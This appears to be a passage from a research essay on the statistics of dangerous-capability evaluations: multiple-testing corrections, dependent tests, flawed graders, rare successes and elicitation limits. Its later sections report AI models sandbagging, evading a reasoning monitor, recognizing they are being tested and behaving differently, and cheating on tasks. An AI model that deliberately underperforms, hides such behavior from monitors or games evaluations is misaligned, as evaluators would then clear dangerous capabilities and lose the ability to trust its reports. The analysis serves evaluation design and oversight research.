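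These results apply to two-sided tests of whether one model is better or worse than another. Comparing three models in pairs can produce p-values that are not PRDS, so the older theorems may not cover these comparisons. Zhang cites an earlier result by Yekutieli that covers pairwise comparisons of up to 68 groups at the 0.05 level, if the group averages are independent and have equal variances. A threshold test is one-sided, because only a high score can raise an alarm and only a low score can clear a domain. The two-sided results therefore do not help a developer that applies Hommel's procedure to a battery of threshold tests.

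The similar conjecture about the Benjamini–Hochberg rule is false. In July, *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (2026) gave a counterexample with correlated two-sided normal tests. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, then showed that at a nominal level of 5 percent, the false discovery rate can reach at least about 6.3 percent for two-sided tests and 8.1 percent for one-sided tests.

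These counterexamples do not contradict the Simes inequality, because they include false null hypotheses. In Lei's one-sided example, the true-null tests are positively correlated with one another but negatively correlated with the tests of real effects. Hommel's procedure would still keep the familywise error rate at or below 5 percent, because its guarantee depends only on the true-null tests. A developer that prefers to control the false discovery rate has to know more about dependence, including how the tests in safe domains relate to those in dangerous ones.

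### Small counts

With 50 tasks and a threshold of 5 percent, the alarm p-value drops from 0.038 for 6 successes to 0.012 for 7 and 0.003 for 8. With ten such evaluations at an alpha of 0.05, the Simes test rejects if at least one has 8 or more successes, at least three have 7 or more, or at least eight have 6 or more.

If the evaluations are independent, the Simes test errs only about 3.2 percent of the time because of these jumps, for a model exactly at the threshold in all ten domains. Wang's proof still applies because it requires only that, for any number a, a true-null p-value is at or below a with probability at most a.

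The unused error rate leaves room for some harmful dependence. For these ten evaluations, the bound that Chi, Ramdas and Wang use for negative dependence is about 3.3 percent, so negative dependence could not push the error rate above 5 percent. Under the worst possible dependence, the rate would be about 9.3 percent, which is well below 14.6 percent but nearly twice the permitted 5 percent.

Clearance tests can be even coarser. Suppose each of ten domains has 59 tasks and a threshold of 5 percent. A model can then get a clearance p-value at or below 0.05 only by failing every task in a domain, which gives 0.048. Hommel's procedure therefore clears either all ten domains or none, so clearing any domain is equivalent to issuing the all-pass certificate, which is valid under any dependence. Holm's procedure could never clear any domain, because its first step requires a p-value at or below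 0.005. With larger evaluations, Hommel's procedure can clear some domains without the others, and its error guarantee again depends on how the tests are related.

Small counts also make PRDS harder to check. When test statistics are jointly normal, the signs of their correlations are enough to determine whether PRDS holds. But two counts can be positively correlated without being PRDS, so a developer needs to explain why the results are correlated.

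### Hommel or Holm when dependence is unknown

Hommel's procedure is most useful when the tests are strongly and positively related, which is also when its guarantee is most secure. In the extreme case where the model is dangerous in all ten domains and the ten reference tests always give the same p-value, Hommel's procedure flags every domain 80 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for Holm's. Positive dependence also leaves a wide margin below the permitted error rate, since the real familywise error rates of both procedures fall to zero in Dey's limit of many positively correlated normal tests.

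The advantage is much smaller when the dependence is weak. It was about one percentage point in the earlier battery of two dangerous domains with independent tests. A developer that knows nothing about the dependence would risk its error guarantee for a gain that might be just as small, so Holm's procedure is the better default.

A developer can also check whether a particular flag depends on the Simes inequality. In the earlier example of four domains, both procedures flagged biology, but only Hommel's flagged cybersecurity. A reader who doubts that the tests are positively related should accept the biology flag at the 5 percent level but treat the cybersecurity flag as a reason to run more tests. The developer still has to name in advance which procedure it will base its decision on.

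If the Simes inequality fails in a battery of alarm tests, the developer gets more false alarms than it planned for. Someone who thinks a missed danger is ten times as bad as a false alarm could accept that risk in return for Hommel's extra power. If the inequality fails in a battery of clearance tests, the developer declares dangerous domains safe more often than its reported error rate implies. A developer that cannot show positive dependence should therefore use Holm's procedure for its list of cleared domains, or the fixed-sequence method if it also wants the all-pass certificate.

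## Whether evaluations that share prompts and graders meet the conditions

Tests in a real battery often share responses, prompts, graders or a computing budget. Shared random noise usually pushes several scores in the same direction, and Hommel's procedure remains valid when it does. Some designs push one score down when another goes up, which can raise the procedure's error rate slightly. A grader that repeats the same mistake is a bigger problem because it makes each individual p-value wrong, and correcting for the number of tests can't fix that.

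### One response, several scores

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that answer from retrieved documents, uses Google's ShieldGemma classifier to judge each response separately for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. The benchmark merges the four verdicts into one label. If a developer instead ran a separate test for each category, one unusually bad response could raise all four scores. Scoring a single agent run for both hacking and research skill would link those two scores in the same way.

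Positively correlated success counts do not always satisfy PRDS, the form of positive dependence that makes Hommel's procedure valid. But PRDS does hold under a simple condition when two tests score the same responses. Suppose a developer draws n tasks independently and scores each response on both tests. Let a be the chance that a response succeeds on the second test if it succeeded on the first, and b the chance if it failed the first. When the first test has k successes, the count on the second comes from k responses with chance a and n − k responses with chance b. If a is at least as large as b, the two p-values are PRDS, because raising k by one changes one response's chance from b to a, which never makes a high second count less likely.

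The argument extends to any number of tests, as long as success on one test never shifts the same response's scores on the others downward. The developer has only one total per test, but it can check this condition on individual responses, of which it may have hundreds.

### Designs that push scores apart

Chi and colleagues list several situations that produce negative dependence, and three of them have close counterparts in a battery.

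The most obvious source of negative correlation is a grader that must put each response in exactly one category, such as biology, chemistry, cybersecurity or harmless. A response that counts toward biology cannot also count toward chemistry. The effect is small when successes are rare. If 5 percent of responses belong in each of two categories, the correlation between the two counts is about −0.05. Having the grader give a separate verdict on each domain, as ShieldGemma does for its own categories, removes the effect.

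Dividing a fixed pool of tasks between tests has a similar effect, since an easy task that goes to one test is missing from the others. If a developer randomly splits the whole pool into ten equal tests, the average difficulties of any two have a correlation of −1/9. The scores are more weakly correlated, because luck on individual responses is independent. This matters mainly when several tests measure one skill, as biology and cybersecurity tasks rarely come from the same pool.

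In the third case, an agent splits a fixed amount of computing time between tests, so more time on cybersecurity leaves less for biology, much as in the round-robin tournament mentioned earlier. The shared budget also lowers the scores, so the tests understate what the model can do. Giving each test its own budget solves both problems.

Negative dependence alone can raise a 5 percent error rate to only about 5.6 percent at most. Chi and colleagues derive a slightly stricter level for negative dependence, which is also valid for positively correlated, normally distributed test statistics. A developer that knew all the correlations had the same sign, but not which sign, could therefore use that level. If a battery mixes shared responses with forced categories, both signs may occur, and Holm's procedure is the safer choice.

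### A grader that misses successes

A grader that overlooks a certain kind of success will overlook it in every run, so the error does not average out. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, analyze a clearance test with an imperfect grader. If a model's true success rate is p, the rate that the grader reports is, on average,

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p,

where TPR is the share of real successes that it counts and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes.

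The table assumes a threshold of 1 percent and a model whose true success rate is exactly 1 percent. It uses two evaluation sizes from the earlier discussion of power: 299 tasks with no successes allowed, and 773 tasks with up to three allowed. The grader makes no false positives in any row.

| Grader | Apparent success rate | False clearance, 299 tasks | False clearance, 773 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
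| Perfect | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Misses 30% of successes | 0.7% | 12% | 21% |
| Misses half of successes | 0.5% | 22% | 46% |

More tasks make the problem worse, because a larger test gives stronger evidence that the apparent rate is below 1 percent, which is true but irrelevant.

Correcting for multiple tests does not help either. Suppose a developer tests ten independent domains with Bonferroni's correction, which requires 528 tasks with no recorded success in each domain. If the grader misses half of all successes, a model exactly at the threshold in every domain has a 7 percent chance of a false clearance in each and a 52 percent chance of at least one, which the correction was supposed to hold to 5 percent. With the same grader and 299 tasks per domain, the all-pass certificate's error rate can also reach 22 percent.

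False positives make a model less likely to clear an evaluation. If the grader wrongly counts 1 percent of failures as successes, the chance that a model with a true rate of 0.1 percent clears the 299-task evaluation falls from 74 percent to 4 percent. In an alarm test, the same errors would cause false alarms.

If the developer knows what fraction of successes the grader misses, which is the hard part to find out, it can lower the threshold to match. The developer then needs 427 tasks without a recorded success if the grader misses 30 percent of successes, and 598 if it misses half.

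### How often language-model graders err

Most published error rates are for graders that judge whether a response is harmful, which is a different task from judging whether a model has solved a hard biology problem. These rates still give some idea of how much graders vary.

In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that accept audio, people checked a language-model grader's verdicts on 500 responses. The grader missed 3 of 186 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. In all 43, the tested model had refused and then discussed the topic harmlessly. Running the evaluation again would probably produce the same kind of mistake.

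Graders did much worse in *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). On responses to benign prompts, they missed 42 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 23 percent of the rest. Human annotators found 45 harmful responses among 1,435, while the graders flagged 352. When real positives are this rare, most flags are false. A safe model's successes on a dangerous-capability test should also be rare, so it makes sense for a person to review every success the grader reports. This removes most false positives with little effort, but it doesn't find the successes the grader missed.

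A grader that agrees well with humans on one set of responses may not do so on another. Developers usually validate graders on fixed test sets and report high agreement. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares such graders with 6,442 human-verified samples from attacks on models' safeguards, and finds them only slightly better than a coin flip on average. One reason is that attacks can produce distorted text unlike what the graders learned to recognize. By contrast, *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports strong agreement between a Claude grader and a human annotator on 185 responses in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.86 for whether a response gave useful harmful content.

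A shared grader can also be reliable in one domain but not in another. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that language models are better at recognizing explicit harms such as violence than at recognizing unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A developer that validates its grader on cybersecurity responses therefore learns little about how many biology successes the grader misses.

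Answer keys can also be wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives the example of an agent that solves a customer-service task but can still be marked wrong because the benchmark's key is incorrect. In a dangerous-capability test, such an error would record a success as a failure, and replacing the language-model grader would not fix it.

### Why a panel of graders helps so little

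A developer might hope to outvote one grader's mistakes with several others. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes with Kish's formula for *effective sample size*,

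k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of votes and r is their average correlation. With k = 9 and r = 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only about 2.6.

The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. On a second dataset, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. Kohli tried more complex ways of combining the votes, but even when these methods used the correct answers, they closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and nine independent voters.

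For a clearance test, the developer could count a success whenever any grader reports one, which would reduce misses but increase false positives. However, no voting rule can correct an item that every grader gets wrong, and all nine models were wrong on 51 of Kohli's 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

Choosing a different kind of grader may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with cheaper, faster "decision models". The two kinds made correlated errors, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of the main decision model, even at high effort. Possible causes include shared training and unstated conventions in the scoring rules, but the data could not separate them. A clearer scoring guide could fix the unstated conventions but not the effects of shared training.

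### Correcting a grader with human labels

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* shows what can happen when researchers validate a grader and then trust its raw scores. A panel of six language models from six providers scored 860 student essays on four topics. The panel's agreement with human raters was "substantial", with a weighted kappa of 0.66. A test on the panel's raw scores found a difference between topics (p = 0.00019), and three of the six pairwise differences remained significant after Holm's correction. The human scores for all 860 essays show no significant difference (p = 0.47), so the p-values given to Holm's procedure were wrong, although the procedure itself worked correctly.

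The evalstats package corrects grader scores with *prediction-powered inference*. This method adds the average gap between human and grader scores (human minus grader), measured on a random sample that people have labelled, to the average grader score on all responses. The confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty in that gap, so it is wider when there are fewer labels. With 30 labelled essays per topic, the corrected p-value was 0.31. Over 300 random choices of which essays to label, the corrected test found a difference 5 percent of the time, as it should if there is none.

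The package then adjusts the corrected p-values for multiple testing. In simulations of the whole process, the error rates stayed close to their targets. A developer running a battery also has to correct each p-value before applying Holm's or Hommel's procedure.

A grader adds less information than its thousands of scores suggest. If N responses have grader scores and L of them also have human labels, the labels are worth about

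L / (1 − ρ² × (1 − L/N))

human labels, where ρ is the correlation between grader and human scores. With 50 labels among 1,000 responses, the sample is worth about 81 labels if ρ² is 0.4 and 345 if it is 0.9. A clearance test with a 1 percent threshold needs 299 tasks, so 50 labels would be enough only with an excellent grader.

A more basic problem is that when successes are rare, the labeled sample may contain none. evalstats requires at least 15 labels per condition and recommends 30. If the model's true success rate is 1 percent, a random sample of 30 responses contains no successes 74 percent of the time. The human and the grader may then agree on all 30, and the correction treats the grader as perfect, although the sample cannot show how often the grader misses successes. The paper notes that perfect agreement on a small sample is suspicious and suggests adding a few artificial disagreements,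 but evalstats did not yet do this automatically.

Another approach estimates the grader's error rates and works backward. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula, which comes from epidemiology:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Sensitivity* is the share of successes that the grader counts, and *specificity* is the share of failures that it rejects. Suppose a grader has the error rates in *SARSteer* and reports a success rate of 15 percent. The formula gives a true rate of 1.5 percent. But specificity was estimated from 314 responses and has a standard error of about two percentage points. If the true specificity is two points lower than the estimate, the formula gives −0.8 percent. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had the same problem in one dataset with only three human labels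 of the rarer kind, where three of the four corrected rates were negative.

Feng and colleagues account for uncertainty about the grader when they set the clearance boundary. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot answers, the false-clearance rate stayed near 5 percent. Their method has more power than human labels alone only if the grader is accurate enough. It also relies on normal approximations, which they warn may fail for rare events. Their illustration uses a threshold of 25 percent, and a threshold of 1 percent is much harder.

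For such a threshold, a developer could check directly for missed successes by collecting 59 responses that experts know to be successes and requiring the grader to recognize all of them. A grader that misses at least 5 percent of successes would pass this check at most about 5 percent of the time. The developer would then require no successes in 314 tasks instead of 299, which allows for a grader that misses just under 5 percent. The check and the clearance test can each use the full 0.05 level, for the same reason that the all-pass certificate needs no correction. A grader that misses 5 percent or more will probably fail the check, and the clearance test is valid for any other grader. But a grader that misses only 1 percent of successes would still fail the check 45 percent of the time, so a developer might prefer to use 93 known successes and allow one miss.

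A model that lacks the capability cannot supply those 59 successes, so they would have to come from experts or a stronger model. The grader may recognize their solutions more easily than those of the model under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that if the grader's error rates differ between models, applying one model's correction to another introduces a systematic bias, which a weak grader amplifies. This problem seems to be the least settled part of clearance testing with automated graders.

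### Near-duplicate prompts

Prompts can also make a single p-value wrong. Suppose a developer writes 30 templates and makes ten versions of each by changing names or details. The evaluation then has 300 prompts, but a model that fails one version will often fail the others for the same reason. If the correlation between results within a template is 0.5, Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of

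300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 55.

After no successes in 300 independent tasks, the 95 percent upper bound on the true success rate is 1 percent. If dependence among the tasks reduces the effective sample size to 55, the bound rises to about 5 percent.

Kish's formula concerns the variance of an average, so it only approximates the upper bound after a run of zero successes, but a more exact calculation gives a similar answer. If the model cannot do most templates at all and solves about half the prompts from the rest, the correlation within templates is 0.5 and the upper bound is 5.0 percent. If success rates vary more smoothly between templates, following a beta distribution, the bound is about 3.4 percent. A developer that treated the 300 prompts as independent would set the clearance threshold at 1 percent. A model whose true success rate is exactly 1 percent would then pass 55 percent of the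 time in the first case and 41 percent of the time with the beta distribution.

When the model never succeeds, the developer cannot estimate the correlation from the data and must either assume a value or do without one. Without an assumed value, the evaluation shows only that the model failed on 30 randomly chosen templates, and the upper bound is 9.5 percent. Writing more templates helps far more than adding versions of the same ones.

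Repeated runs raise the same issue. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on all similar questions. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability is about generalized accuracy, because an attacker will not limit themselves to the developer's questions. Running 60 tasks five times each gives 300 results, but if the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, they provide only about as much information as single runs of 100 independent tasks.

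Keller and colleagues recommend a *generalized linear mixed model*, which in its simplest form is

log-odds of success on question i = average level + effect of question i.

The statistical model treats the question effects as random draws from a normal distribution. Repeated runs let it separate variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. In an evaluation of 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks, it usually gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than a simple average did, but it required more assumptions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, illustrates the separation with a group of AI models that averaged about 83 percent on each of two question sets, one about tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table questions, the AI models were more consistent across attempts at the same question, but their performance varied more between questions.

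A developer could add an effect for each template to this model. This would work well for evaluations with a reasonable number of successes, but not for a clearance test with none, because the results would have no variation to separate.

### Correlations across models measure something else

Hommel's procedure depends on whether two tests of one model tend to err together, and published correlations between benchmarks don't measure this. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and calculated how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranks the models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, did the same for agent-safety benchmarks with up to 22 models. Both groups wanted to know whether the benchmarks measure the same thing, and rankings suit that purpose.

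Differences between models can be much larger than those errors. Suppose the true success rates on two tests vary across models with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and sampling error has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the true rates rise and fall together but the errors are independent, the correlation between scores across models is 400/425, or 0.94. If the true rates are unrelated but the errors are identical, the correlation is 25/425, or 0.06. A developer that used these correlations to judge whether the errors are dependent would wrongly conclude that they are strongly dependent in the first case and nearly independent in the second.

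Wang and colleagues' results show how unstable such figures can be even when used as intended. Across seven models, recognizing harmless agent behavior on one benchmark seemed to trade off against avoiding harmful tasks on another, with a rank correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. The negative figure would have been no reason to worry about negative dependence in a battery, since each model ran only once per benchmark. Wang and colleagues note that their resampling does not capture how scores would change if the models ran again.

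Desai and colleagues found that, in some cases, benchmarks with the same format or task structure ranked models more similarly than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. This suggests that the scoring method can bias results in favor of some models.

### An experiment that would measure dependence

To measure how test errors are related, a developer would hold one model fixed and repeat the whole battery. Each repetition would use newly sampled prompts, new responses and a grader drawn at random from a set of acceptable ones. The correlation between two tests' scores across repetitions would estimate the dependence between their errors. With 100 repetitions, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.1, which is small enough to detect a strong correlation but not the −0.05 from the earlier example of forced categories.

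Parts of this design already exist. In a study of 14 models, Princeton University researchers ran each task five times and also reworded the prompts. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) analyzes repeated runs with a random effect for each prompt. *Skewed Score* (2025) uses simulated data to show how a statistical model can include effects for both graders and items. *AI Cartography* (2026) divides the variance of leaderboard scores among several crossed sources, such as the benchmark and the model's architecture. The same method could divide the variance of one model's scores among prompts, runs and graders.

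The developer should score every response with every grader to learn why scores are correlated, which matters as much as how strongly. Hommel's procedure can tolerate correlation caused by luck in the responses. But if scores are correlated because some graders are stricter than others, the difference is a source of bias, since the real battery will use only one grader or one fixed panel.

Repeating a battery of agentic tasks 100 times would be very expensive, but it is often unnecessary. If two tests score the same independent responses, the correlation between their totals equals the correlation between their scores on a single response, so one run of 300 tasks provides 300 observations. If two tests use separately sampled prompts, separate runs and separate calls to a fixed grader, their random errors are independent by design. A model that almost never succeeds produces too few successes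 to estimate these correlations, so the developer would need to use easier tasks or a stronger model and assume that the same pattern holds for the original tasks and model. Repetition also cannot reveal a mistake that every grader makes, so the experiment still needs responses labelled by human experts.

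## What a certificate would still leave out

Suppose a battery has independent tasks and accurate graders, and a model passes every domain at the 0.05 level. The certificate is then valid, but it may not justify the claim that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. The threshold may be too high to exclude rare successes, the testers may not have brought out everything the model can do, or the developer may have kept testing until the model passed.

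### Successes too rare to rule out

A method that works once in 100,000 attempts can still be dangerous if an attacker can automate the attempts. Over 100,000 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 63 percent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how rare successes can become before a test that finds none stops being useful evidence. Kaur writes about harmful outputs, but the same arithmetic applies to successes on dangerous tasks.

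The calculation compares a dangerous model, with success rate p, and a safer one, with rate r × p, where r is less than 1. In n independent trials, the dangerous model has a clean result with probability (1 − p)^n and the safer one with probability (1 − rp)^n. The ratio of the two is

[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n ≈ e^(−np(1 − r)).

After a clean result, the tester multiplies the odds that the model is the dangerous one by this ratio. A ratio close to 1 leaves the odds almost unchanged. If the tester wants a ratio of at most τ, the lowest success rate for which n trials are enough is about

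p = −ln(τ) / (n × (1 − r)).

Kaur assumes that a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 trials, compares a dangerous model with one that is half as risky (r = 0.5), and requires a clean result to halve the odds that the tested model is the dangerous one (τ = 0.5). The boundary is then 0.693/50,000, or about 1.4 in 100,000. At that rate, the dangerous model has a clean result 25 percent of the time and the safer one 50 percent. At a tenth of that rate, the figures are 87 and 93 percent, so a clean result hardly distinguishes the two models.

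The boundary depends on all three choices, and on the independence of the trials.

| Change to the calculation | Boundary, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4 |
| Compare with a model that never succeeds | 0.7 |
| Require a clearance test at the 0.05 level instead | 3.0 |
| Require the odds to fall by a factor of 100 | 9.2 |
| Write 25 versions of each prompt, with a correlation of 0.1 | roughly 4.7 |

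Kaur derives the standard from costs. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds before testing are even, a clean result has to lower the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of 100. That takes 915 trials if the dangerous rate is 1 percent, and 92,097 if it is 0.01 percent. A bare pass on a clearance test is weaker evidence. With 299 clean tasks and a threshold of 1 percent, the odds fall by a factor of about 20 if the alternative is a model that never succeeds, but only 4.5 if the alternative is one at half the threshold.

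Current evaluations are far from the boundary. The largest of the eight suites that Kaur examines has 2,100 prompts, so a clean result could show only that the rate is below about 0.14 percent. Kaur does not claim that any biological or chemical capability lies below the boundary, since nobody has measured these rates well. If one does lie below it, a developer would need another kind of evidence to rule it out.

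A clean result also applies only to tasks like those in the test. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But those queries came mostly from ordinary users, and the tasks that matter here are the ones an attacker would choose. There is no large public collection of real attacks to use for comparison.

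### Better attacks instead of more prompts

A more effective way to gather evidence is to use a procedure that would probably succeed against a dangerous model and probably fail against a safe one. Let q1 be the chance that the procedure succeeds if the model is dangerous, and q0 the chance if it is safe. Each failed attempt multiplies the odds of danger by (1 − q1)/(1 − q0).

In Kaur's illustration, an expert campaign to break a model succeeds with probability q1 = 0.9 if the model is dangerous and q0 = 0.1 if it is safer. One failed campaign divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. The developer would need about 4,400 failed fixed prompts to match that if each prompt succeeded 0.1 percent of the time on a dangerous model and 0.05 percent on a safer one. The reduction also depends on how rarely the campaign succeeds on a safer model. If q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.85, five failed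 campaigns lower the odds by a factor of only 7.6, less than the single campaign did.

A campaign counts as one trial even if the expert sends hundreds of prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or a new random seed. Counting the prompts separately would make a single failed campaign look like hundreds of independent failures.

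To learn q1, the developer needs a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the capability. For a clearance test, the developer could first require the procedure to succeed in ten out of ten campaigns against the reference model. A procedure with a true success rate below 74 percent will pass this check less than 5 percent of the time. If the rate is 74 percent or higher, the chance of three failed campaigns in a row against an equally capable model is at most 1.8 percent. The developer could therefore clear the new model after three failed campaigns against it, using thirteen campaigns in all. Kaur notes that developers often build such reference models but almost never report how well their procedures work on them.

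This reasoning assumes that the new model is as easy to break as the reference. If the new model recognizes the test and holds back, its q1 is lower than the measured value, and the failed campaigns are weaker evidence than they seem.

### The model as prompted and equipped

A success rate depends on the model's prompts, tools, computing budget and safeguards as well as the model itself. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card calls its evaluations a "lower bound" on potential capabilities, because more prompting, further training, longer runs or better software around the model could bring out more. Such efforts to bring out a model's best performance are called *elicitation*.

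Better tools can greatly raise a model's score. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a class of memory errors. When Google's Project Naptime gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt, about 14 times as many, and all of them with several attempts. To allow for a 14-fold increase and still stay below a 5 percent threshold, a developer would need about 850 clean tasks instead of 59.

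Testers sometimes do not reach the model they mean to test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's safeguards kept flagged prompts from reaching Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the switch appeared only in a separate log. Testers using the programming interface got a refusal. A clearance test that counted those refusals as failed attempts at the task would be valid for the product while its safeguards stayed in place, but not for the model without them.

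### Deliberate failure

A model can also *sandbag*, or deliberately perform below its ability. If it fails a task on purpose, the tester records a failure, just as when a grader misses a success. The table shows how often a model would pass a 59-task evaluation with a threshold of 5 percent.

| Share of tasks it fails on purpose | True rate 5% | True rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | almost never |
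| Half | 22% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 74% | 30% |

In every case, the p-value on a clean result is 0.048. The calculation assumes the model tries its best, but the count of successes doesn't show whether it did.

Testing more domains offers little protection if the model sandbags in all of them. In the earlier example of four independent evaluations, a model exactly at the threshold in every domain gets a false certificate about once in 180,000 attempts. If it deliberately fails 90 percent of the tasks, it gets one in 31 percent of attempts.

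OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra can deliberately underperform when told to. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the instruction lowered its accuracy from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. If a developer had set a threshold of 80 percent and used 400 questions, the model would pass at the lower score with a p-value below one in a million, although its normal accuracy is above the threshold. OpenAI also ran a monitor that checked Astra's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When Astra was instructed to evade detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11 percent of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of them for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

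That is evidence of ability, not of inclination, since Astra was following instructions. The best evidence against real sandbagging has come from reading models' reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident. The Astra results make the same check less reassuring for newer models.

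Other methods of detecting deliberate underperformance have problems too. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows an idea from clinical psychology: someone who scores well below chance on a multiple-choice test must know the right answers to avoid them. But the small language models it tested, when told to underperform, tended to favor certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers, so the expected below-chance scores did not appear. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that detectors based on a model's internal activity vary between models and generalize poorly to new kinds of deception.

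Low scores can also have innocent explanations. In one of the biology tests that OpenAI is retiring, the model has to pick which of five proteins binds to a target. Random guessing should score about 20 percent, yet Astra scored 0.0 percent. OpenAI did not tell the model that there was exactly one right answer, so Astra may have named several proteins or none. A developer would have to read the transcripts to find out.

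### Recognizing a test, and cheating on it

Models increasingly recognize that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed this awareness in 41.1 percent of samples at one high reasoning setting and in 50.6 percent at the maximum setting. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not treat Astra's low rate of misbehavior as substantial evidence about its alignment. OpenAI writes that tests on which a model reasons about how it will be graded can be treated much like tests it saw during training.

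Anthropic's latest models show the same trend. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the rate of evaluation awareness for Claude Mythos 5.2 as 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. Anthropic counts a transcript only if the model's internal activity connects the awareness to a choice it made. The post criticizes Anthropic for not estimating how much the awareness changes behavior, or in which direction. In June, Anthropic had reported only modest effects on the behavior of Claude Sonnet 5.

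A small experiment suggests that the effects may be growing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that invited cheating, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the work very tentative, and it used a single task, chosen because it was likely to show a difference.

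These studies measure how models behave, not what they can do, so none of the percentages can be used directly in the sandbagging table. But they show that a model can tell when it is being tested and act differently, which is most of what selective sandbagging would require.

Cheating can distort a capability score in either direction. Some early versions of Astra learned from the name of a setting in the biology test being retired that each question had a single right answer. On ExploitBench, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then successfully exploited a different one it recalled from memory. Because such shortcuts raise the score, they make clearance harder and cannot cause a false clearance. But if the grader gives zero for cheating, as in OpenAI's exercises on improving a small model, a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly will look weaker than it is.

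### Can an evaluation set an upper bound?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can show what a model can do but not the limit of what it can do. Testers have no principled method for telling whether they have found the best way to use a model, and further training, new tools or examples in the prompt might let it succeed where it failed before. A model that barely fails at every part of a dangerous task might also learn the missing skills while doing it. Under this argument, a certificate bounds only the performance that the testers obtained, and how much better the model could do is unknown.

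Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* replies that a developer needs to find only the most that a particular adversary could get from the model under particular conditions, not the model's absolute limit. If the adversary is a lone terrorist, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more skill and labor, so the terrorist probably cannot do anything with the model that the team cannot. As new tools and training methods appear, the team can use them to repeat the tests. The developer must keep the model on secure servers so that it can still respond if the model fails a later test.

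The two sides disagree less about misuse than they seem to. Barnett and Thiergart accept that such evaluations can work in principle if the testers are better than the attackers, though they doubt that current testers are, especially when the attackers are governments. A certificate could therefore state which attacker it covers, what tools and effort the testers used, and when it expires. This would be a narrower claim than "the model lacks the capability", but the tests could support it.

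The harder case is a model that pursues its own aims, because it may be better at using its abilities than any tester is at eliciting them. Redwood Research's answer is to train the model on some of the dangerous tasks and test it on others. If the model is sandbagging during training, the training should remove the habit, probably after only a few examples, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule to learn. This works only under several conditions:

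- The model must sandbag on the training tasks as well as the test tasks. With ten tasks split in half, a model might hold back on just one important task in the test half.
- The people or programs that score the training must recognize good work. They may not if the model's best strategies are unlike anything a human would try.
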